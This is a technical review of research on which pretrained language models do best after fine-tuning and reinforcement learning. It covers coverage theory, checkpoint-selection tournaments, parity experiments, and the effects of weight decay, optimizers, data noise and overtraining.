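The researchers could compute coverage in these experiments because they had created the data distribution. Coverage can also be computed directly when one model learns from another whose probabilities are available. It generally can't be computed for ordinary text, because nobody knows how probable an answer was under the distribution that produced it. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because it needs only the model's probabilities.

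To choose among a few checkpoints, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that uses the other candidates in place of the unknown distribution. It compares each model with every other model and measures the share of held-out answers to which the opponent gives at least N times as much probability. A model's score is its highest share against any opponent, and the model with the lowest score wins. The tournament requires only one scoring pass per model over the reference answers.

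At N = 20, the tournament chooses model C over model D, because C gives an answer 20 times D's probability on 10% of prompts and D never gives an answer 20 times C's probability. At N = 5, it chooses D, because D gives an answer ten times C's probability on 90% of prompts. In the path-finding experiment, the checkpoints that the tournament selected had better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL.

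The guarantee is looser than these examples suggest. For any a between 0 and 1, the winner's coverage at level N^(1+a) is, up to a constant factor, no worse than the sum of the best candidate's coverage at level N^a, 1/N^(1−a), and a term that shrinks with more held-out answers. With N = 100 and a = 0.5, this relates the winner's coverage at 1,000 to the best candidate's coverage at 10, plus 0.1. The method also only compares candidates with each other, so it can't detect when all of them give some answer almost no probability.

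A more serious problem is that the tournament can favor a model for matching the reference's wording. In the earlier example of a 100-token answer, a tournament at N = 100 would select model A, which was far more likely than model B to reproduce the reference but far less likely to succeed. The coverage profile has the same weakness because it compares the probabilities of whole answers, including their wording.

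Chen and colleagues define an alternative, answer-level coverage, which compares the total probability of a final answer over all the ways of reaching it. By this measure, the ratio would be 2,000 for A and 5 for B. Answer-level coverage is enough for best-of-N when only the final answer matters. But an evaluator can't measure it with one pass along a reference, and in practice has to sample answers and check them.

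### How far the assumptions hold

The main theorem assumes that the family of models includes the true data distribution. If it doesn't, minimising the loss can select a model with poor coverage even when a better one is available. Chen and colleagues prove this with two candidates, one slightly wrong on common prompts and the other exactly right on those but far off on rare ones. The second can have the lower loss. The assumption failed in practice in the path-finding experiment, where the transformer couldn't learn to tell the two types of graph apart and its coverage deteriorated. The tournament doesn't need this assumption.

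Chen and colleagues list further simplifications. They assume that pretraining and post-training use the same distribution of prompts; a mismatch would add another factor to the bounds. They also treat the training text as prompts paired with responses, which describes SFT better than pretraining. Finally, covering the data helps little unless the data contains good answers to the task at a reasonable rate.

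The link to RL is weaker than the link to best-of-N, because best-of-N always samples from the base model, while RL samples from a model that changes as it trains. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that best-of-N results are a strong indicator of results after RL, but they say the minimal conditions for RL to succeed are unclear.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study models in which only the last layer is trainable and each prompt has one correct answer. Let α be the probability that the base model gives that answer. They prove that raising this probability to 1 − ε takes a number of reward checks that grows roughly as (1/α + 1/ε)/γ², where γ measures how cleanly the model's features separate right tokens from wrong ones. Halving α therefore at most about doubles the number of checks. But if the base model does no better than random guessing,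 α shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer, and the number of checks can grow just as fast.

A reward after every token avoids that barrier. In the earlier example, where five deciding tokens each have a probability of 0.2, the model would need an average of five attempts per token instead of 3,125 attempts at the whole answer.

RL can be slow even when the right answer starts with a high probability. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a task in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best answer. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind most RL for language models, still drives that answer's probability close to zero before recovering it. Getting within ε of the best possible reward takes a number of training steps exponential in 1/√ε. Average reward rises throughout, and the problem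 occurs even with exact gradients.

The best answer can lose probability because it competes with answers that are nearly as good. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, a near miss has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.5, and many answers with a reward of 0 share the rest. One exact step of size 1 raises the near miss to 0.524 and lowers the best answer to 0.198, while the average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.67. In Huang and colleagues' task, the best answer's probability keeps falling for much longer.

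Their construction uses a single prompt, so it must depend on graded rewards. With a pass/fail check on one prompt, the average reward is the probability of a right answer, so it can't rise while that probability falls. It is less clear how often the problem arises in ordinary RL with pass/fail rewards, where many prompts share the same weights. Penalising the model for drifting from the base model is a common precaution, but it doesn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues prove that, for models with fixed features, the guarantee is restored if the penalty instead measures drift from a recent version of the model and that version is updated repeatedly.

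None of these theorems predicts which base model will be best after SFT. The main coverage theorem applies to SFT and describes how well the resulting model will cover the examples, but it doesn't relate that coverage to the base model's starting probabilities. A base model with poor coverage can still do well after SFT, because SFT supplies the right answers. How many examples SFT needs probably depends on what the model's internal features already represent. Coverage is computed from output probabilities alone, and Chen and colleagues leave a version that accounts for internal features to future work.

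### Rare worked answers in the parity model

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which greedy decoding performs at chance although the model has learned a reliable method. The task is again parity, where the answer is the product of d input bits, each +1 or −1. A share p of the training examples are long, listing the running product after each bit, and the rest give only the final answer.

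Long answers are much easier to learn than short ones. Each token in a long answer is the previous token multiplied by the next bit, which a model can learn quickly. A short answer requires the product of all d bits in one step, and researchers believe that neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn this. During pretraining, the model therefore learns to give long, correct answers with probability p and short, random ones with probability 1 − p. Its accuracy when sampling is p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2, which is 62.5% when p = 0.25.

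Greedy accuracy depends on the first two tokens. A long answer always starts with the first bit. A short answer matches that bit half the time by chance, so the first bit has probability (1 + p)/2 and greedy decoding chooses it. The model then continues with the second running product with probability 2p/(1 + p), or stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p). When p is below 1/3, stopping is more probable, so greedy decoding outputs the first bit as its final answer and is right half the time. Above 1/3, it continues and is always right.

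At p = 0.25, the probabilities are 0.6 for stopping and 0.4 for continuing, so the token that leads to the right answer ranks second, as in the candidate-set hypothesis. On a long reference answer with 50 bits, the model's first choice is wrong only at that position, so its top-1 accuracy is 98%. Coverage is also excellent, with Cov_N equal to zero for every N above 2, because the model gives long answers as often as the data does and correct short answers half as often.

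RL succeeds by changing how often the model uses the method it has already learned. Tsilivis and colleagues analyse STaR, an algorithm that samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. All the long answers pass the check but only half of the short ones do, so if a fraction p of the sampled answers are long, the fraction among those kept is 2p/(1 + p). Each round doubles the odds of a long answer. From p = 0.25, one round raises the fraction to 0.4, which is above the threshold. Passing the threshold takes four rounds from p = 0.05 and nine from p = 0.001.

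The proof covers a chain of linear predictors trained with a reward that checks every step of the answer. Total training grows only polynomially with d, as long as p, the share of long answers in the pretraining mix, isn't exponentially small in d. If long answers are rarer than that, the pretraining data doesn't contain enough of them for the model to learn the method. More training on the original mix wouldn't fix greedy decoding, because the model would keep matching the same proportions. SFT on long answers alone would in effect set p to 1.

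Tsilivis and colleagues found the same behaviour in transformers. With d = 50 and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy was still at chance after 50,000 pretraining steps of 256 sequences each. RL then raised it to 100% with a tiny fraction as many sequences, while answers grew from one token to 50. Three RL algorithms worked, although STaR was unstable at high temperature when the reward checked only the final answer. In separate runs with d = 25, the threshold for greedy accuracy was close to the predicted 1/3.

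RL could fail if it started too early. The answers then grew longer without becoming reliable. With p = 0.05, RL was unreliable after 20,000 pretraining steps and succeeded more often after 50,000. Greedy accuracy wouldn't distinguish those checkpoints, since both would be at chance. Sampled accuracy would help only slightly, because it can't exceed 52.5% at that p. Pass@10 wouldn't help, since guessing alone would bring it to 99.9%. A better test is the probability the model assigns to a complete, correct long answer.

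The arithmetic is unusually simple in this task because the short answers are pure guesses and the long ones are never wrong. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models from scratch to multiply numbers of four, five or seven digits, again mixing worked and unworked answers. When worked answers were rare, greedy accuracy stayed near zero in pretraining, and RL raised it quickly in most settings. The threshold for greedy decoding was nearer 1/2 here, as expected when the two formats differ from the first token, because greedy decoding then follows the more common format. With seven-digit numbers and p = 0.1, no run learned the worked method in pretraining, and RL failed too.

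The test closest to normal practice used Llama 3.2 3B, an open base model from Meta. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned it on grade-school maths problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned with all the solutions. RL closed the gap quickly, even when it started after a single pass through the examples. Accuracy then rose past that level, and the final answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that accuracy first improved because RL made the model write worked solutions more often, and that the later gains drew on Llama's original pretraining.

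## Experiments comparing differently pretrained models of the same size

Since 2022, several groups have tested which base models do best after fine-tuning. They change one part of the pretraining recipe, such as the objective, the data or the optimizer, and fine-tune the resulting models. The studies of next-token models report loss or perplexity but not top-1 accuracy, so they can show that perplexity ranks models wrongly, but not whether top-1 accuracy would rank them better.

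### Fifty variants of one model

Zeng and colleagues continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model for 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways. They varied the training objective, the mix of sources, the filtering of documents by length, and the learning rate. They then fine-tuned every variant on commonsense reasoning, answering questions with a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory.

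Fifty variants form 1,225 pairs. A score predicts a pair correctly if the variant with the better score also performs better after fine-tuning. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Score of the base model | Commonsense | Questions with a document | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Hidden-span perplexity | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot, commonsense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
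| Few-shot, with a document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Learned combination | 75% | 73% | 75% |

To measure hidden-span perplexity, the evaluator hides 15% of a text in short runs of tokens and has the model fill them in. A few-shot score is the model's accuracy when the prompt includes a few solved examples. The few-shot score on a task did not always predict fine-tuned performance on that task well. For questions the model had to answer from memory, its predictions were worse than guessing.

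The learned combination is a set of decision trees that takes all five scores for each of two variants and predicts which will do better after fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues trained it on pairs from 60% of the variants and tested it on pairs from the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. Its accuracy was near chance when two variants ended up almost equal, and about 90% for the 20% of pairs that differed most. Perplexity predicted the better variant less accurately as the difference grew. A team using the learned combination would have had to fine-tune the seven or eight variants it ranked highest to be sure of including the best one.

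The combination makes less than half as many errors as perplexity, but perplexity is a weak baseline here, because always choosing the variant with the *higher* perplexity would have been right in 62% to 67% of pairs. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the decision trees use this reversed relationship. If so, some of the 75% accuracy would probably disappear in a set of variants where lower perplexity went with better performance after fine-tuning.

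### How much comes from mixing training objectives

The comparison was arguably unfair, because only some variants continued to train purely on next-token prediction. Others trained only to restore hidden spans, and others on mixtures of several objectives. Perplexity here measures next-token prediction, which the span-only variants were no longer trained to do. One span-only variant had the worst perplexity of all 50, at 3.27, yet its commonsense score after fine-tuning was about 75, level with the best.

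Mixed objectives don't fully explain why perplexity fails to predict commonsense reasoning after fine-tuning, because it also fails among the 15 variants that trained only on next-token prediction. In the scores that Zeng and colleagues published, the variant with lower perplexity was better after fine-tuning in only about 30% of the pairs among those 15, much the same as in the full set.

The learning rate seems to be a large part of the reason. Here are the variants with the lowest and highest learning rates for five of the objectives, all with the same data:

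| Training objective | Next-token perplexity | Commonsense score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 2.53 → 2.58 | 70 → 71 |
| Next token, after a given prefix | 2.54 → 2.62 | 70 → 74 |
| Next token and hidden spans | 2.53 → 2.62 | 70 → 73 |
| Next token, prefix and hidden spans | 2.53 → 2.60 | 70 → 74 |
| Hidden spans only | 2.65 → 3.27 | 74 → 75 |

In every row, a higher learning rate goes with worse perplexity and a better fine-tuned model, though the gain is only about a point for plain next-token training. All the variants started from an existing model, so larger steps may have moved them further from weights that already predicted the next token well. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this or any other mechanism.

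The choice of test text matters too. The perplexities were measured on the Pile, a broad collection that includes computer code and scientific papers. The next-token variant trained only on ordinary web pages had a higher perplexity than the one trained on the standard mix (2.75 versus 2.54), but scored slightly higher on commonsense reasoning. Its extra training included no code or papers, which the commonsense tasks hardly need.

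Mixed objectives help explain why the alternative scores did well. Hidden-span perplexity was 8.0 or lower for all 25 variants that had trained on hidden spans and 9.0 or higher for the 25 that hadn't. After fine-tuning, the span-trained group averaged 72.8 on commonsense reasoning and the other group averaged 71.6. So hidden-span perplexity partly reflects the training objective, which a team choosing between its own models already knows.

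The few-shot score with documents has a similar problem. For every objective, it rises by at least four points between learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.00075, while the fine-tuned commonsense score rises by at most about one point. It would be useful to know how well these scores rank models that differ only in their data, or only in another factor that shows up less directly in the scores.

### Earlier evidence from models that fill in blanks

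Before decoder models that predict the next token came to dominate the field, much research used masked language models such as BERT. Masked models learn by filling in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Researchers usually hid 15% of the tokens.

In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022), Wettig, Gao and colleagues found that large models pretrained with 40% of the tokens hidden did better after fine-tuning on standard language-understanding and reading tasks than those pretrained with 15% hidden, although they were much worse at predicting hidden tokens. Even hiding 80% preserved about 95% of fine-tuned performance. The researchers separated two effects of heavier masking. Hiding more of the context makes each prediction harder, which hurts, but each text also yields more predictions to learn from, which helps.

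This is weaker evidence against perplexity than it looks, because perplexities at different masking rates aren't comparable. In "The capital of Australia is ___", the visible words almost determine the missing one. If "capital" and "Australia" are also hidden, many words fit each gap, so the same model will have a much higher perplexity because the test is harder. Testing both models at the same masking rate would make their perplexities comparable, but it would favour the model that had trained at that rate. Zeng and colleagues tested all their variants at a 15% masking rate, including some that had trained with half the text hidden in places.

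In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues compared models with the same objective and practically the same loss. They used artificial data simple enough for models to reach the lowest possible loss. Models that reached it still differed on later tasks, depending on their size, the training algorithm and how long training had continued. They proposed that some models transferred better because they had found flatter solutions, where the loss rises little when the weights change slightly. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. Models with a smaller trace tended to transfer better, and the researchers proved in a simplified setting that the noise in ordinary training favours flatter solutions.

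That measure hasn't worked everywhere. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained masked models on molecules written as strings of symbols and tested them on 36 tasks such as predicting chemical properties. Neither the Hessian trace nor a measure based on gradients reliably predicted fine-tuned performance, and neither did loss. With the model size fixed at 4.87 million parameters, more data always lowered the loss, but fine-tuned performance typically improved only up to 2.7 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell at 5.3 billion. Each run made four passes through its data, so the models with more data also trained for longer. Molecular strings are very different from English, and flatness may still be informative for ordinary text.

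### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. The common optimizer AdamW does this by subtracting γλθ from each weight θ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Many developers use λ = 0.1, and those who tune it usually choose the value with the lowest validation loss, the loss on text held out from training.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, asked whether that weight decay value also gives the best model after fine-tuning. By plasticity they mean how well a model learns from further training. They pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on six sets of worked solutions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. They also ran tests with commonsense questions and safety training.

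The clearest disagreement came from the OLMo-2 design with about 1 billion parameters, trained on 140 tokens per parameter:

| Weight decay | Validation loss | Perplexity | Benchmark accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 13.6 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 13.7 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 15.0 | 56% |

Both models with higher loss did noticeably better than the default model after fine-tuning on the worked solutions, and the one with a decay of 0.3 did best. The model with a decay of 1.0 did better than the default even though its perplexity had been 10% worse and its benchmark accuracy five points lower. Han and colleagues conclude that weight decay doesn't seem to affect accuracy before fine-tuning, which fits their shorter runs but not this one. They don't report the models' top-1 accuracy in predicting the next token.

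One weakness of this comparison is that Han and colleagues took the model with a decay of 0.1 from an earlier project and trained the others themselves, so the result depends on the two projects having matched everything else. Their smaller runs support it, though less dramatically. With 20 tokens per parameter, the lowest loss came at a decay of 0.5 for two Llama-2 designs and 0.6 for OLMo-2, but a decay of 1.0 gave the best fine-tuned models in all three cases. For the 4-billion-parameter Llama-2 design, 1.0 gave both the lowest loss and the best fine-tuned model.

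Higher decay in pretraining also gave better results throughout a test of different fine-tuning setups. Four of the shorter-run OLMo-2 models were each fine-tuned on two datasets with 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and batch size, for 216 runs in all.

Loss still seems good enough to rule out bad decay strengths, but it can't reliably pick among reasonable ones. Within each group of models, lower loss tended to go with better results after fine-tuning, and an extreme decay of 10 badly damaged pretraining. But each group had at most ten models, and on one task, leaving out a single model could change the sign of the correlation.

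To look for the mechanism, Han and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment or topic of a text from a model's internal features. The probes were generally more accurate on models with higher decay, and models with more accurate probes tended to fine-tune better. If useful information is already easy to read out, fine-tuning may only have to connect it to the new task.

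They also found that stronger decay simplified the matrices that control attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens affect the next prediction. At a decay of 1.0, the effective number of dimensions in one type of attention matrix fell by about half. A third effect was less overfitting, with a smaller gap between loss on training text and on new text. All three changes accompany better fine-tuning, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show which, if any, causes it. It is hard to change the attention matrices while keeping a model's internal features the same.

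### Muon and AdamW

An optimizer turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW adjusts each weight's step separately, based on that weight's recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimizer, updates each weight matrix as a whole, with about equal strength in all the directions the matrix can represent. Muon usually reaches a given pretraining loss faster than AdamW, and developers of some leading models, including Kimi K2, have adopted it or a variant.

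Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that a base model's lower loss didn't always carry over to fine-tuning. They did nearly 600 pretraining runs, with models of 30 to 600 million parameters, and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on mathematics, general instructions and music. They measured each fine-tuned model's loss on the new task, and its loss on the original pretraining text to see how much it had forgotten. They then compared the best trade-offs between the two losses that each base model could reach.

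Muon had lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every data budget. Among 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 2.4 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on mathematics questions, those trained with Muon also had the better trade-off between loss on the new task and forgetting. With more pretraining data, the AdamW models reached lower loss on the new task and forgot less. This reversal remained when Li and colleagues chose the pretraining settings by results after fine-tuning instead of by pretraining loss.

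The crossover came at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and only 10 for the largest. The difference in total tokens was much smaller, at 9.6 billion and 6 billion. Modern pretraining runs go far past both points. It is less certain that the pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger.

To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues looked at how securely a model holds its correct predictions. They define the margin-to-spread ratio as

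(correct token's logit − average logit of the wrong tokens) / standard deviation of the wrong tokens' logits.

Two models can have the same cross-entropy loss but different ratios of the correct token's logit to the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' logits. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 wrong tokens whose logits follow a bell curve centred on zero. One model gives the correct token a logit of 14, and its wrong logits have a standard deviation of 2. Another gives the correct token 16.5, with a standard deviation of 3. Both assign the correct token a probability of about 0.76, so their losses are equal, but the ratio is 7 for the first model and 5.5 for the second.

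A higher ratio guarantees that more of the wrong tokens will stay below the correct one if random noise disturbs the logits. Fine-tuning also changes the logits, so predictions with a high ratio might be less likely to change. But the guarantee applies to noise proportional to the spread of the wrong logits. With noise of a fixed size, the second model could be safer if the noise were large enough.

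Li and colleagues also analysed a much simpler system, a single matrix that learns to match pairs of random vectors. They compared Muon with plain gradient descent, which is easier to analyse than AdamW. After one training step on a large enough set of pairs, gradient descent has the higher ratio. Its advantage approaches a factor of 3π/8, or about 18%, as the number of pairs per dimension grows. Simulations with 10,000 steps showed the same trend.

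The language models followed the same pattern. At positions where a model's first choice was right, Muon had the higher typical ratio after little pretraining, and AdamW had the higher one after a lot. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the crossover in the ratio may come at a different data budget from the crossover in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also measured success by loss on the new task, which can mislead for the same reasons as pretraining loss, and didn't test whether the fine-tuned models gave right answers.

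### Random noise in the pretraining data

Web data contains some gibberish, for example from pages decoded with the wrong character set. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) added random tokens to the training text of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% when 5% of the data was noise, and by about 1% when 20% was noise.

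The loss did not reliably track performance on later tasks. In one model, the noise consisted of token numbers spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. In another, the numbers clustered around the middle, which made the noise easier to learn. The model with clustered noise had the lower loss on clean text, but did worse when Ru and colleagues trained a classifier on its internal features:

| Pretraining data | Accuracy, linear classifier | Accuracy, small neural network |
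|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 5% evenly spread noise | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20% evenly spread noise | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5% clustered noise | 69.8% | 71.1% |

These are averages over four text-classification tasks. The deficit of over one point appears with the linear classifier but not with a small neural network trained on the same features, so the features still contained the information, but in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use as well. Most of the deficit comes from two tasks on film-review sentiment. On a task on newsgroup topics, the model with clustered noise did slightly better than the one with evenly spread noise.

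This is the weakest of the reported reversals. Ru and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only the classifier, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which might remove the difference. Their theory explains why noise has so little effect on the loss, but they didn't test why clustered noise made the features harder to use.

### Reshaping predictions before reinforcement learning

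The studies discussed so far used some form of supervised training after pretraining. For RL, the candidate-set hypothesis might suggest keeping the base model's predictions varied so that it has more answers to try. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the pretraining objective.

They treat each prediction in ordinary training as a separate RL attempt, in which the reference token earns a reward of 1/p, where p is its current probability, and every other token earns nothing. Wu and colleagues change the reward to

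(1/p)^((1 − p)^β).

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training. When the reference token has a probability of 0.5, a β of −0.25 strengthens the push towards it by 14%, and a β of 0.5 weakens the push by 18%. The negative setting makes the model's predictions more concentrated, while the positive one spreads probability more widely, giving higher entropy.

They also tried two rules based on the model's 100 most probable tokens. One gave a small reward to wrong tokens within the top 100, which should reserve some probability for plausible alternatives. The other gave a small penalty to wrong tokens outside the top 100.

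With each setting, Wu and colleagues trained models on 500 billion tokens, then on another 100 billion with more reasoning material, and finally with RL on mathematics problems. The models that went through all three stages had 4, 10 and 20 billion parameters, though the two larger ones use only a small fraction of them for each token. Perplexity ended up similar across settings, so it failed to separate these models rather than ranking them wrongly.

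The settings did differ after RL. In the 4- and 10-billion-parameter models, the concentrated setting scored higher than the high-entropy one on average accuracy, majority votes over 128 answers, and pass@64. The high-entropy models quickly lost their variety once RL began, and their answers became much shorter. Penalising the tokens outside the top 100 also worked well and gave the best results in the 10-billion-parameter model.

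Wu and colleagues describe the penalty on unlikely tokens as promoting precision, but also as maintaining high *local* entropy, since the probability it removes from the tail can spread over the most likely tokens. The benefit may therefore have come from removing improbable tokens while keeping several good ones likely, rather than from precision alone. Rewarding wrong tokens in the top 100 was less successful. Before RL, it gave about the same reasoning results as ordinary training and uneven results on factual knowledge.

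This is compatible with the coverage theory. The even split in the path-finding example helped because either rule could be right, whereas a general rise in entropy also gives probability to tokens that are never right, and those errors accumulate over a long answer. The base models in this study fit that explanation, because the concentrated setting had higher pass@k in mathematics and coding even when k was large.

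Wu and colleagues attribute the better RL results to a better range of answers for RL to explore. But the concentrated models already scored higher than the ordinary ones on knowledge and reasoning tests before RL began, so they may have done better after RL because they were better models to begin with. Separating the two explanations would require models that perform equally well before RL and differ only in how they distribute the remaining probability. The advantage also depended on model size. After 500 billion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter models averaged 31.4 with the concentrated setting, 31.6 with ordinary training and 31.1 with high entropy, and these differences are too small to favour any of them.

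## Experiments comparing checkpoints of one training run

Checkpoints from one run share their design, data mix and random seed, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between separately trained models. Training time still varies, as does anything that changes on a schedule during the run, especially the learning rate. From one checkpoint to another, loss can improve while task performance gets worse, or the reverse.

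### When loss rises and accuracy keeps improving

Loss on new text normally falls throughout pretraining, because the model rarely sees the same document twice. When data is scarce, developers repeat it, and the model eventually starts to memorise it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the model had about a fortieth of the data that a standard rule recommends for its size. Validation loss was lowest at epoch 16 of 100 and rose for the rest of the run.

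*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows why loss alone can misjudge a checkpoint. Ni, Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary next-token model with 1 billion parameters on 1.5 billion tokens for 64 epochs, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the right and wrong options of multiple-choice questions. Judged by loss, most of the run harmed the model. Once it began to overfit, the right and wrong options both became less likely, but the wrong ones lost probability faster, and the gap kept widening until training ended. Accuracy on downstream tasks often kept improving too.

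A multiple-choice score depends only on which option is most probable. Suppose the right option starts with a total loss of 10 and a wrong one with 11, and these losses then rise to 12 and 14. The right option becomes about seven times less likely, but its share of the two options' combined probability rises from 73% to 88%.

Ni and colleagues suggest that repetition makes the model overconfident on certain passages. Confident mistakes raise the average loss a lot, but they may fall on tokens that no question depends on. The researchers expect the same to hold when a model writes its own answers. In their tests on Python code, validation loss began to rise early, and coding scores typically fell later.

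The widening gap is an average over all the wrong options, but the model gets a question wrong if even one of them ranks above the right option. Overfitting also eventually hurts performance. When Ni and colleagues trained ordinary models on 1 billion tokens for 96 epochs, those with 8 billion parameters did worse on the benchmarks than those with 1 billion. The 64-epoch model's rising loss was a poor guide to what it could already do, but nobody fine-tuned it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the late checkpoints would also have been better starting points for SFT or RL.

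### When the base model improves and the fine-tuned model gets worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pretraining can improve a base model but make it perform worse after fine-tuning. They gave the same instruction tuning, which is SFT on requests and suitable responses, to checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Before tuning, performance improved steadily with more pretraining. After tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. It was also up to 3% worse at following instructions, which the tuning was meant to teach.

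Springer and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a badly chosen rate doesn't explain this effect, which they call catastrophic overtraining.

The problem longer pretraining caused depended on the fine-tuning task. When the same checkpoints were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the image scores. But the later checkpoints lost more of their existing ability with text, and on one benchmark they ended up worse than earlier ones. So "harder to fine-tune" can mean that a model learns the new task less well or that it forgets more of the old ones, and a team may care about only one of these problems.

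OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. Springer and colleagues leave open whether it would decline there. Developers already train at similar ratios: Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

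### Growing sensitivity to changes in the weights

Springer and colleagues' explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile, so the same amount of change to its weights during fine-tuning does more damage. With more pretraining, the base model at first improves faster than this damage grows. Beyond some point the damage grows faster, and the fine-tuned model gets worse.

Adding random noise to a model's weights is a way to test the effect of changing them without the complications of a real fine-tuning task. In one experiment, small models with 15 to 90 million parameters were pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and then noise was added to their weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity on web text by more in the models with more pretraining. As pretraining increased, the perplexity of the noisy models first fell and then rose. With more noise, the rise began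 after fewer pretraining tokens.

They also prove that this happens in a much simpler system, a network of two d × d matrices whose product has to match a target matrix. Such a network learns the target's components one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. In the idealised case, learning a component of strength σ and then adding noise with standard deviation γ to every weight changes the loss by

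(2dγ² − σ)σ.

Learning a component of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but the noise then disturbs that component too, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the two effects cancel at σ = 0.5. Learning a component of strength 1 lowers the noisy loss by 0.5, whereas learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Longer training adds weaker and weaker components, so it must eventually raise the noisy loss if the noise stays the same.

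Fine-tuning changes a model's weights systematically, unlike random noise, and a careful engineer can keep the changes smaller. Springer and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the small models on six tasks, including mathematics, code and text classification. At a fixed learning rate, longer pretraining always led to more forgetting, measured by perplexity on web text. When they chose the best rate for each model, web-text perplexity still eventually got worse with longer pretraining on four of the six tasks, while perplexity on the new task got worse on only two. The controlled tests are therefore stronger evidence that longer pretraining increases forgetting than that it makes models worse at learning new tasks, and they measure both only by perplexity.

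Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, reproduced the growing sensitivity in models of 20 to 150 million parameters, though the two teams overlap. They relate forgetting to the curvature of the loss. If the pretraining loss is nearly flat on average at the end of training, a small change Δ in the weights raises it by about

½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ,

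where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change and κ is the curvature in that direction. Doubling the change quadruples the forgetting, and doubling the curvature doubles it.

Watts and colleagues then trained models to avoid high curvature. At each step, their method moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The resulting base models had loss similar to or worse than that of ordinary ones. But when 60-million-parameter models of both kinds had learned a code dataset equally well, pretraining loss had risen by about 0.1 in the new models and 0.5 in the ordinary ones. The new models also forgot less than ordinary models with equal base loss, so the benefit wasn't just a result of slower training.

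### How much learning-rate decay explains

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss. A later checkpoint in a single run has therefore seen more tokens and trained at a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that this confounds their OLMo-1B comparison.

The lower learning rate is a plausible cause because it lets training settle in sharper valleys of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle there. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold. Language models are trained with more complicated optimizers, so the exact limit may not apply to them.

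In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) looked for this effect in the released checkpoints of five models. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed, which is close to Springer and colleagues' test of sensitivity. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run before it decayed. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after SFT jumped at the same point.

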